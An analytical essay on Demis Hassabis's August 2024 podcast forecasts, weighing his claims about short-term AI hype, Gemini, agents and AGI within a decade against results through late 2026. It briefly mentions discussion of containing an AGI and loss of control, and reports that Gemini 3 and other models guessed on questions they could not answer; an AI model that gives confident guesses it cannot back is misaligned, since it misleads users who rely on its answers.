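# Demis Hassabis's August 2024 podcast forecasts: AGI within a decade, and AI overhyped in the short term

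## The August 2024 episode and what "unreasonably effective" meant

In a podcast episode released on 14 August 2024, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that people were overrating artificial intelligence in the short term and underrating it in the long term. He also said he would not be surprised if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived within the next decade. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Others in the field use less demanding definitions, so two forecasts that give the same date for AGI may be about different kinds of system.

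The episode, Fry's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024), runs for just under 50 minutes. The interviewer, Hannah Fry, is a mathematician and BBC presenter who was then Professor in the Mathematics of Cities at University College London. Google DeepMind commissioned the series, according to the credits in its *The Podcast*, so Hassabis was speaking on his own company's programme. The conversation was friendly but covered some awkward subjects, including whether anyone could contain an AGI. Hassabis answered that nobody yet knew how.

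### Hassabis and Google DeepMind

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The laboratory became known for AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google also had a second AI group, Google Brain, which worked more on language models and on features for Google's products. According to the introduction to a 2023 podcast, transcribed on Podchaser, ChatGPT had caused a surge of interest in AI and Microsoft was threatening Google's search business. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, responded by merging the two groups into Google DeepMind. In 2024, Hassabis was running a research laboratory that also had to supply products to one of the world's largest consumer companies. He therefore had a commercial interest in how the public saw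 AI, and his complaint about hype partly went against that interest.

He no longer holds that post. On 5 August 2026, in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google announced a reorganisation that made Hassabis chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Google's models. According to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. The change came when Google's next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left. Hassabis told staff that he believed AGI was close.

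### Gemini, Project Astra and some terms

Most of the conversation is about large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, a model produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Repeating that step many times yields an answer, an essay or a computer program. A multimodal model handles images, sound and video as well as text.

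Google released the first version of Gemini, its main family of multimodal models, in December 2023, eight months before the August 2024 episode. Hassabis told Fry that the project had existed for only a year and that he hoped it would be "right at the forefront" by the time they next spoke, which suggests he did not think it was there yet.

Project Astra was a prototype assistant that Google DeepMind showed in May 2024. The user points a phone or a pair of glasses at something and asks about it aloud, and the system answers from what the camera and microphone pick up. (OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra is unrelated.) The podcast returned to the project in December 2024, and the episode's title in Fry's list for *Google DeepMind* still used the phrase "exploring" a universal AI assistant.

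Hassabis expected agents to be the next generation of AI. An agent plans and takes actions towards a goal. For example, it would book a journey, while a chatbot that only answers questions would describe how to book one.

The term "open weights" matters for the part of the interview about openness. A model's weights are the numbers that training has adjusted, and together they determine what the model does. A company that releases open weights lets anyone download them, run the model and alter it, and cannot take them back afterwards.

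### The course of the conversation and the record of it

The interview moves from the present state of AI to the far future, and the question of when AGI will arrive comes up only in the last minute.

| Time | Subject |
|---|---|
| 3:22 | The explosion of public interest, and why chatbots are "unreasonably effective" |
| 8:40 | Hype in the short term and in the long term |
| 10:58 | Gemini and Project Astra |
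| 15:40 | Benchmarks, then agents |
| 18:50 | Research inside Google, and releasing models in stages |
| 28:16 | Open publication and open weights |
| 31:42 | Containing an AGI |
| 33:00 | Regulation, and tests for dangerous abilities |
| 37:10 | What AI could not yet invent, and life after AGI |
| 39:49 | Sharing the benefits, misuse and loss of control |
| 43:06 | International scientific cooperation on the last steps to AGI |
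| 45:34 | The mysteries of the universe |
| 49:24 | When AGI might come |

The recording is the primary source, and two written accounts make it easier to check. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped* is a short press report with several exact quotations. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Demis Hassabis*, gives much fuller notes, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum two days after the episode's release. His notes mix quotation with paraphrase and put his own interpretations in square brackets, so only the words inside his quotation marks count as Hassabis's own. Both accounts quote the most important sentence, in which Hassabis says of AGI, "I wouldn't be surprised if it comes in the next decade".

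Stein-Perlman also warns that the YouTube chapter marks are mixed up and that the question about regulation comes five minutes after the regulation chapter ends. A later copy of Google DeepMind's YouTube description lists regulation at 33:00, the same time as in his notes, so the company has probably corrected the marks.

### Why language models surprised Hassabis

The episode takes its title from Hassabis's description of chatbots as "unreasonably effective". The phrase echoes a 1960 essay in which the physicist Eugene Wigner called mathematics unreasonably effective in the natural sciences, meaning that it works better there than anyone can readily explain. Hassabis made a similar point about language models. The Decoder quotes him as saying that they are "learning in an abstract domain", and he found it surprising that they could infer some things about the real world from that.

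The episode's official description also mentions the unexpected emergence of "conceptual understanding and abstraction". Abstraction here means picking up a general pattern and applying it to cases not in the training data. Hassabis had described a related effect on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that when a large model gets better at coding, its general reasoning can improve too. He called this evidence of some transfer between subjects and said he would like a lot more of it.

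Hassabis's surprise makes sense only in light of his earlier beliefs, which he explained at length to the writer Sebastian Mallaby. The two met often in a north London pub over almost three years, and Mallaby reports their conversations in *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

Hassabis had worried about grounding, the connection between a model's words and the things they refer to. He described a 1990s AI system with a large database, which might include the statement that a dog has legs. Given a picture of a real dog, the system had no way to match the word "legs" to the pixels that showed them. Adding more statements would not have helped, because they would only have connected words to other words. Many researchers concluded that a machine would need senses, and perhaps a body, before its words could mean anything.

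Hassabis drew a further reason from neuroscience, where one school of thought, which he called "action in perception", holds that a creature cannot perceive the world properly unless it also acts in it. He gave weight as an example. A person can read what a tumbler weighs, but someone who had never picked anything up could hardly imagine how lifting one would feel.

These beliefs shaped DeepMind from the start. Mallaby writes that its founding business plan listed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" among mistaken but influential hypotheses. Hassabis thought that an intelligent machine would have to learn from experience, either as a robot or by acting in a simulation such as a game. DeepMind also built language models. The episode's further reading on Fry's Global Player page includes the research paper on Gopher, a large language model that DeepMind described in 2021. But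 by his own account, Hassabis was slow to see how much language models mattered.

Hassabis gave the example of a dropped glass and said that one would probably not learn from Wikipedia alone that it smashes. An invented example shows how a model might learn this from a wider range of text. Suppose one story reads "The glass slid off the counter onto the tiles, so she went to get the", and the next word is "dustpan". In another story, a plastic cup falls and the next word is "cloth". Neither story mentions whether anything broke. But over many thousands of such passages, "dustpan" will appear far more often after glass or china falls on a hard floor than after plastic falls, or after glass falls on a thick carpet.

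Training rewards better predictions. A model will predict these passages better if its internal numbers track a property that glass and china share and plastic lacks, and another that distinguishes tiles from carpet. Together, those two features can function as a physical rule that brittle things break on hard surfaces. The model can then apply the rule to objects that never appeared together in its training text, such as a porcelain chess piece and a marble stair. It is harder for the model to learn how the chess piece feels in the hand, since people seldom write such things down.

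Hassabis gave Mallaby two reasons why he had misjudged language models. The first was that language turned out to be "more inherently grounded than we thought". He attributed this partly to feedback from the people companies hire to test their models, and said that the models in effect learn from them how to be grounded. Commonly, a tester picks the better of two answers to the same question, and further training makes answers like it more likely. Testers draw on their experience of the physical world. For example, a tester who has broken a glass will mark down an answer that says a dropped glass bounces.

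Feedback from testers is probably the smaller part of the explanation. Testers contribute very little material compared with the trillions of words in the training text, which contained the dustpan pattern before any tester saw the model. The people who wrote that text have handled glasses too. Testers mostly select among things the model can already produce.

His second reason was that human behaviour seems to vary less than he had thought. Some years earlier, he said, he would have guessed that capturing its full range took perhaps 10^50 bits of information. He now put it at around 10^13, or ten trillion. The internet holds roughly fourteen trillion words, and training on them seems to be enough to cover most of what people do. He had expected models trained on that much text to still perform pathetically.

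This is a very loose measurement. It compares bits with words, but that hardly matters because a word carries only a handful of bits and the two estimates differ by a factor of 10^37. A more serious weakness is that Hassabis sees the models do well at what people ask of them, mostly in writing, and infers that the internet contains nearly all of human experience. That test would miss skills that people practise without describing them. Mallaby notes that the internet may not capture minority languages or cultures.

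There is also a philosophical objection that correct answers cannot settle. A critic can accept that a model reliably answers questions about when glass breaks and still deny that the word "glass" refers to anything for the model. On Hassabis's account, the model is connected to real glasses through the people who wrote the text and rated the answers. Whether this indirect connection counts as grounding depends on how one defines the term. For predicting what AI systems will be able to do, reliable answers are what matter, and the evidence on reliability had gone against his earlier view.

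Hassabis later gave up more of that view. In a 2025 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), he discussed models that learn from video. These models seem to pick up intuitive physics by watching, without having a body or acting on anything, and he took this as a challenge to the neuroscience theory he had once found persuasive.

His misjudgement is relevant to how we read his forecasts. He was one of the most experienced people in the field, yet he underestimated the method that came to dominate it and held to his reasons for years. In the episode, shortly after he corrected this view, he was impressed by the models but still unwilling to call them close to complete.

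According to Stein-Perlman, Hassabis said that nobody knew how to design a system that could come up with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, or invent Go. He was talking about having the original idea, since AlphaGo had already played Go better than any human and he thought AI was close to giving substantial help with proving theorems. In a January interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he listed reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large goal into smaller goals and then into steps. He also complained that the models were very strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others, whereas an AGI ought to be consistent. The most practical gap in August 2024 was that AI could answer questions but, as Hassabis told Fry, did not yet work as a digital assistant that could act for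 its user.

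## Near-term hype, Gemini and agents: the claims of 2024 and the record to 2026

Hassabis thought AI was overhyped because people, particularly start-ups and venture capitalists, were exaggerating what it could already do. The Decoder quotes him on the "crazy ideas" that investors were chasing before the technology for them existed. But he thought people underrated AGI and what would follow from it, such as cures for diseases and clean energy.

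The remark resembles Amara's law, the American futurist Roy Amara's observation that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Neither Amara nor Hassabis said how long the short run or the long run lasts.

"Overhyped" could mean that the models of 2024 were less able than people said, that useful products would take longer to arrive than people expected, or that investors were paying too much. One of these can be true without the others. A company can sell a useful product and still be a bad investment at its price, and a model can have abilities that no product yet uses.

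Investors were already arguing about prices when the episode came out. In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published the essay "AI's $600B Question". He took Nvidia's expected yearly revenue from data-centre chips, about $150 billion, doubled it to cover buildings and power, and doubled it again so that companies selling AI services could earn a 50% margin. On this arithmetic, customers would have to spend about $600 billion on AI to justify one year of building. The same month, Goldman Sachs published a set of interviews titled "Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?" Technology shares fell sharply on 5 August, nine days before the episode, though partly for reasons unrelated to AI.

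### Combining AlphaGo with Gemini

Hassabis was more concrete about agents. He said DeepMind was in a good position to build them by "combining AlphaGo with Gemini". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he also discussed adding search, planning and the training methods of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, to language models.

AlphaGo used two neural networks. One looked at the board and gave each legal move a probability, roughly the chance that a strong player would choose it. The other estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A search procedure then explored possible continuations. In simplified form, at each step it followed the move with the highest value of

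Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where P is the first network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, Q is the average result of those tries, and c sets how much the search explores. A plausible move that the search has hardly tried gets a large bonus. The bonus shrinks with every try, so the search gradually concentrates on moves that have turned out well.

The networks improved through reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. AlphaGo played many games against versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely.

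In an agent, a language model takes over the job of proposing moves. Suppose a user asks for a ticket that reaches Edinburgh before noon on Friday and costs less than £100. The process might run as follows:

1. The model proposes a few next actions, such as searching for trains, searching for flights or checking the user's calendar.
2. A second model, or the same one in another role, estimates how likely each action is to end in a suitable ticket.
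3. The system looks a few steps ahead along the better paths and drops those that fail, for example because the only cheap train arrives at 12:40.
4. It takes the best first action, sees what happens and starts again from there.
5. During training, a checker compares the finished booking with the request. Actions that led to success earn a reward, so the model proposes better actions next time.

The language model matters because an assistant, which can type anything into any website, has far more options than a Go player on a board of 361 points. A model trained on a lot of text about how people book journeys can narrow these options to a few sensible actions.

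The rest of the method is harder to transfer. The rules of Go determine exactly what each move does, and the final position shows who won. An AI travel agent has to guess how a website will respond, cannot always get a refund, and may not know about a condition the user forgot to mention. Hassabis accepted much of this in his next conversation with Fry, released in December 2025 and transcribed by Versolexis. He said that search on top of language models was still at an early stage and that nobody could yet use these systems as reliably as DeepMind had used AlphaGo, which was easier "because it was just a game". Some models now reason for longer before they answer, but he guessed that they were only halfway to using that time well.

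Reinforcement learning has so far been the more successful half of the combination. Most reasoning models, as far as their makers have described them, search more loosely than AlphaGo did, by writing out one long line of thought in which they can try an idea and abandon it.

The approach works best when a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. Hassabis told Fry that in these fields models could generate practically unlimited training data for themselves. Programming also became the first large business for agents. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In a January 2026 interview at Davos (Kantrowitz, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*), Hassabis gave "kudos" to Anthropic for its programming agent, Claude Code. He had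 predicted the direction correctly, but a competitor was the first to profit from it on a large scale.

### From Project Astra to working agents

Google released Project Astra to the public in parts. In December 2024 it showed a new version along with Gemini 2.0 and agents for games and web browsing. Cheung's *Demis Hassabis on Gemini 2.0, Project Astra, Agents, Gaming with Elon* covers these announcements. In 2025 Gemini Live, the voice mode of the Gemini app, gained Astra's ability to discuss what a phone's camera shows. Paying customers got the feature first, and Google opened it to all Android and iPhone users in May.

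This gave people an assistant that could see and talk, but getting it to act for them took longer. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google had just released Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's own data, and called it "the first baby steps". Google was also starting to test an inbox that would take over routine email. He had concluded that a phone was the wrong device for much of this, because people want their hands free when they cook or walk around a city. He hoped smart glasses made with Samsung, Warby Parker and Gentle Monster would start to appear by the summer of 2026.

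Seventeen months after the 2024 episode, Hassabis also said that with Gemini 3 Google finally had AI "maybe powerful enough" for a universal assistant. So by his own account, he had been right in 2024 that the technology was not ready.

Other companies also had trouble delivering AI assistants. Humane began selling a $699 badge with a built-in assistant in April 2024. Within a year it had sold most of its assets to HP and switched off the service. The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld device released the same spring, was supposed to operate apps for its owner, but reviewers found that it worked with only a few and often failed. In June 2024 Apple presented a version of Siri that would use personal information and act across apps, then postponed it in March 2025. Heath reports in *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind* that by January 2026 Apple had agreed to use Gemini to power Siri.

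Individual products are weak evidence about agents in general, since a gadget can fail for other reasons, such as a bad battery. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a broader test from 240 real projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are 28.9 hours and $633 because some projects took more than 100 hours.

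An agent receives the written brief and input files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and judge whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that companies cannot train their models on them.

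In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six of the private projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 95 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

These figures fit Hassabis's forecast quite well. Fourteen months after he spoke, agents still failed almost every project, and thirteen months after that the best one completed two in five. However, the index by Mazeika and colleagues excludes projects that require talking to a client, which the assistant he described would have to do all the time. The automation rate also gives a small job the same weight as a hundred-hour one, so a rate of 41% doesn't mean that agents could do 41% of freelance work by hours or by value.

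### Gemini's place among its competitors

Hassabis had hoped that Gemini would be at the forefront by the time he and Fry next spoke, and it was. They spoke in December 2025, just after the release of Gemini 3. Fry described the model as leading on a whole range of benchmarks, but she was presenting Google DeepMind's own podcast. Apple's choice of Gemini for Siri is better evidence, because Apple was relying on the model for one of its main products.

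The lead did not last. Nolan reports that Google had planned to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 and was still months behind in August. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the Gemini project, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start a company to automate scientific research, with Alphabet among its investors. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on news of the August reorganisation.

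Google still had a very large audience. State of AI's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Racing to Become the Same Company* (2026) reports that Gemini had more than 950 million monthly users in the second quarter, while ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users. Google was much weaker among companies buying AI for programming. State of AI cites estimates from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic had 54% of that market and OpenAI 21%, which leaves at most a quarter for Google and everyone else.

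Gemini 4 put Google back in the lead in the autumn. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, called one version, Gemini 4 Carbon, "the new #1". It found that Carbon guessed on 11% of the questions it could not answer correctly, against 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Fry had raised guessing as a fault of Gemini 3, and Hassabis had agreed that the model sometimes answered when it should have declined. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in November. The ranking of the top models now changes every few months, so a claim to be "at the forefront" applies only to a particular date.

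### Did people expect too much?

The evidence supports Hassabis on what models could do in 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a best score of 24.5% around the end of that year on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. A system that fails about three out of four such tasks is not very useful as a digital assistant. By the end of 2025 the best score had risen to 72.6%.

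People disagree more about how soon good products would follow. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Todd writes that he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

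Todd's evidence on revenue needs checking, because one widely reported figure for OpenAI was misleading. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) by the end of 2026. Todd says they had reached $100 billion by July. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI alone was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected this to $50 billion. The higher figure counted sales through cloud companies in full, as Anthropic does, but OpenAI normally records only its own share of certain partner sales.

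Todd does not appear to have used the inflated number. He links his count to data from the research group Epoch AI, where You and Bye's August figures are just over $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, or about $105 billion together. Another count from late July, in Axios (2026), was higher still, at about $120 billion.

Anthropic's figure would be lower if it counted partner sales as OpenAI does, but it would have to fall by more than $15 billion, or 23%, to bring the August total below $90 billion. With OpenAI at $50 billion in October, Anthropic's figure would have to fall by 38%, even if it had not grown since July. The superforecasters' estimate was therefore probably too low under either accounting method.

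Todd's results contradict Hassabis less than Todd's title suggests. They cover a period that began in early 2025, and he mostly scores people who forecast carefully, whereas Hassabis was complaining about founders and investors. The closest group in Todd's comparison is the leaders of AI companies, the only group that tended to be too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would take six months took six to 18.

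Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Much of the unexpectedly fast progress came in 2026. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, so anyone who promised a rapid transformation of the whole economy was wrong.

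Hassabis was right about products if "short term" meant about a year, but he was too cautious, at least about programming and mathematics, if it meant two years or more.

### Investors and the talk of a bubble

In December 2025, Fry reminded Hassabis of his remark, and he replied, "I still subscribe to that". He thought parts of the industry were probably in a bubble, such as start-ups that had barely begun work but were raising money at valuations of tens of billions of dollars. He saw real business behind the valuations of the big technology companies, though he added that it "remains to be seen". He called the excitement "almost an overreaction to the underreaction", because hardly anyone had believed in AI when he co-founded DeepMind.

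He repeated most of this to Kantrowitz a month later. Kantrowitz suggested that the industry could collapse if training larger models brought little improvement, small models became as cheap to run as a web search, and the enormous data centres turned out to be useless. Hassabis called this plausible but unlikely. He also said there was a "huge capability overhang", meaning that existing models could do far more than anyone had yet used them for.

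That is a considerable change from 2024, when he complained that people credited AI with abilities it did not have. By January 2026 he thought that even its makers might not know everything it could do, and his remaining complaint was about the prices of some start-ups. His view of the bubble also suited his employer, Alphabet, because the companies he considered weak were new competitors and he said Alphabet would do well whether or not a bubble burst.

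AI stocks did fall in October 2026, after a report about OpenAI's revenue (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026, "Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...").

This is weak evidence about whether investors were paying too much in August 2024. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, closed at about 17,200 on the day of the episode. On 4 December 2026, after the falls, it stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua (December 2026), in "U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...". Someone who bought the index when Hassabis spoke was still about 40% ahead. Many Nasdaq companies have little to do with AI, and the index leaves out the private start-ups he was criticising,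 so his criticism remains untested.

Cahn's arithmetic gives more support to the doubters. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, a third of the revenue Cahn had said in 2024 was needed. Customers could still make up the difference over several years, but the companies have meanwhile committed to spending much more. Mills's September report puts Anthropic's future obligations for computing and infrastructure at $518 billion. Revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, but investors could still lose money if it does not keep growing for years.

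### A version that could be scored

Hassabis's remark cannot be judged right or wrong as he worded it. He did not say whose expectations were too high, what they were about, or when the short term would end. Almost any outcome would fit, since a failed start-up in 2025 would count as evidence of hype and a breakthrough in 2026 as evidence that people had underrated the long term.

A testable version of Hassabis's claim would name a group of people, a measure and two dates. He would be right if the group's median forecast of the measure turned out too high for the earlier date, meaning AI was overhyped, and too low for the later one, meaning it was underrated.

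The figures above allow a partial test for short-term hype among people who made careful forecasts, and they don't show any. The forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $90 billion at the end of 2026, and actual revenue had probably passed that by the summer.

One way to test Hassabis's claim about short-term hype would have been to ask the founders and venture capitalists he had in mind, in August 2024, what share of paid freelance projects an AI agent could complete by October 2025. The result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. If their median answer had been 10%, he would have been right about the short term. The later date, for testing his long-term claim, could be August 2034, the end of the decade in which he said AGI might come. He has not softened that claim. At Stanford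 in 2026, he predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026)), by which he meant the approach to AGI.

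## AGI within a decade: where the forecast came from and how it moved

In the last minute of the August 2024 episode, Hassabis said of AGI, "I wouldn't be surprised if it comes in the next decade", which would mean by August 2034.

"I wouldn't be surprised" commits Hassabis to very little. It is weaker than a median estimate, which is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. Few people are surprised when a die lands on one or two, although the chance is only a third. If AGI has not arrived by September 2034, Hassabis will not have been wrong, because he only rejected the view that AGI within ten years was next to impossible.

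He had said almost the same thing six months earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, told him that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, thought 2028 was the most likely date, and asked for his own estimate. Hassabis declined to give numbers, saying that there were too many unknowns and that human ingenuity could produce surprises that would "meaningfully move the timelines".

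### The twenty-year project

Both times he based his answer on DeepMind's original plan. In 2010 the founders thought of the company as a twenty-year project, ending in 2030, and he believed it was on track. He found this remarkable because the end of a twenty-year project usually stays twenty years away.

In April 2026 Hassabis told Harry Stebbings, host of the investment podcast 20VC, where the figure came from. According to Versolexis's transcript, he said that he and his colleagues had extrapolated growth in computing power and progress in algorithms. He added that Legg's blog posts are still online "for people to check".

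One of those posts is Legg's *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), which he wrote as a researcher at University College London, before DeepMind existed. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) repeated Legg's dates the same month, so Legg cannot have changed them later.

Legg began by plotting the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and extending the trend to 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that hardware would probably not be the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

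Neuroscience encouraged Legg. Researchers had evidence that the brain learns from rewards by a method AI already used, adjusting a prediction when events turn out better or worse than expected. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, was a harder problem, but Legg guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models that could do its job, before neuroscientists had explained how it works.

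Legg's reasoning has held up fairly well. Supercomputers passed 10^18 calculations per second in 2022, two years late. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a size companies first reached in 2024, peaks at about 10^20 at the lower precision that AI training needs. Most of the techniques he listed, such as deep belief networks, have fallen out of use. But Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, within his ten years.

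From all this Legg derived a probability that "roughly human level AGI" would arrive in each year. The most likely year was 2025, the date he had been giving for a decade. The average was 2028, because he also gave some weight to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

DeepMind's plan was therefore slightly more cautious than Legg's forecast. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* repeats Hassabis's statement that Legg predicted 20 years, but the 2009 post implies 15 to 18.

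Legg's predicted date for human-level AI held steady, but he became less certain of it. In 2009 he gave little probability to any date after 2036. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

### Hassabis's dates from 2023 to 2026

Transcripts exist for several of Hassabis's later statements, including a January 2026 session at Davos, which the World Economic Forum published, and the Stanford talk, which McDowell (2026) introduces. Others are known from press reports. *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) covered a May 2023 conference. *Google Deepmind CEO believes artificial general intelligence (AGI) will emerge* (Denzer) relayed a CNBC report of a London briefing. *DeepMind CEO* (Axios) comes from a May 2026 interview. The most recent forecast appeared in a Wall Street Journal profile, summarised in *'It's Soon':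 AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

| Date | What Hassabis said | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | By 2033 | Bove |
| February 2024 | Would not be surprised by "AGI-like systems" within a decade | By 2034 | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| August 2024 | Would not be surprised by AGI in the next decade | By 2034 | Google DeepMind |
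| Early 2025 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Denzer |
| January 2026, Davos | "the same kind of timeline"; later, "five to 10 years" | Even odds by about 2030; 2031 to 2036 | World Economic Forum |
| February 2026, India | A window longer than three to five years | Extends past early 2031 | Kanchwala |
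| April 2026 | "a very good chance" within five years | By 2031 | Versolexis |
| May 2026 | About 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
| May 2026, published in June | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

Press accounts of Hassabis's earlier AGI timelines differ. According to Kanchwala, the Wall Street Journal put his estimate earlier in 2026 at three to five years, while other outlets reported longer periods. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* takes another range from a Semafor interview.

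Hassabis caused some of this confusion himself. At Davos, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded him that he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and he said his timeline was about the same. Later in the session he said AGI was five to ten years away. Taken literally, that range begins in 2031, after the end of the period to which he had given a 50% chance. He was probably speaking loosely and repeating the round numbers he had used ten months before.

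The late end of Hassabis's range has moved most, from 2035 or 2036 until January 2026 to 2031 by May and 2029 by October. His central estimate has moved much less, judging by the years he named. In early 2025 he gave even odds of AGI by about 2030, in May 2026 he said "about 2030", and in October he said roughly 2029. But the middle of his five-to-ten-year windows was around 2033, and measured from there his estimate has moved about four years earlier.

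When Stebbings asked in April whether AGI was closer than he had thought, Hassabis replied, "Not really." By October he was saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

The table partly supports Hassabis's claim that the project has been on track since 2010. His estimate of the time left until AGI has not stayed at twenty years. It fell from twenty years in 2010 to about five in early 2025 and two or three in October 2026. But a consistent forecast can still be wrong. As he describes it, the 2010 plan had an end date but no dated milestones, so "on track" means only that he still expects AGI at about the original time. His 2023 and 2024 statements don't establish even that, because "within a decade" fits 2033 as well as 2030.

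### His reasons for changing the date

In May 2023 Hassabis argued that progress had been "pretty incredible" and that he saw no reason for it to slow down. At Davos he explained why another year of fast progress had not brought his date forward. A computer can check code or a proof, but testing a prediction about a new chemical compound may require a laboratory experiment, which takes time however capable the model is.

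By April he was more impressed, and told Stebbings that AI was ahead of his expectations in most areas. He mentioned video models and Genie, a Google DeepMind system that generates worlds a user can explore. He said models still improved a lot when made larger, though less than they once had.

In May he cited agents as the reason. He told Axios that people could see them "really happening now" and could imagine how useful they would be in another year. At Stanford he added that several things he had thought were further off were coming together. Coding agents were also making AI researchers more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement" to distinguish it from a system that improves itself without people. Kanchwala quotes no new evidence for the October change.

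### Posing a problem and solving it

People using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This does not refute Hassabis, because his 2024 example was coming up with the conjecture rather than proving it.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the endless sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The same function equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^−s), for each prime number p, so it contains information about how the primes are spread out. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. He found that the points where it equals zero determine how far the number of primes departs from a smooth curve. The zeros at the negative even numbers are easy to locate. Riemann hypothesized that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2.

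Riemann wanted to know how many primes there are below a given number. Nobody had asked him about these zeros, so he had to see for himself that extending the function would help, that its zeros mattered, and that they might all lie on one line. Someone who tries to prove the hypothesis starts with the finished statement.

The two tasks also give a model different feedback. A proof-checking program can accept or reject every attempted proof, so a model can learn by trial and error, but no program can reliably check whether a new question is worth asking. A computer could produce millions of facts like the absence of primes between 1,327 and 1,361, but mathematicians would not spend 167 years on one of them.

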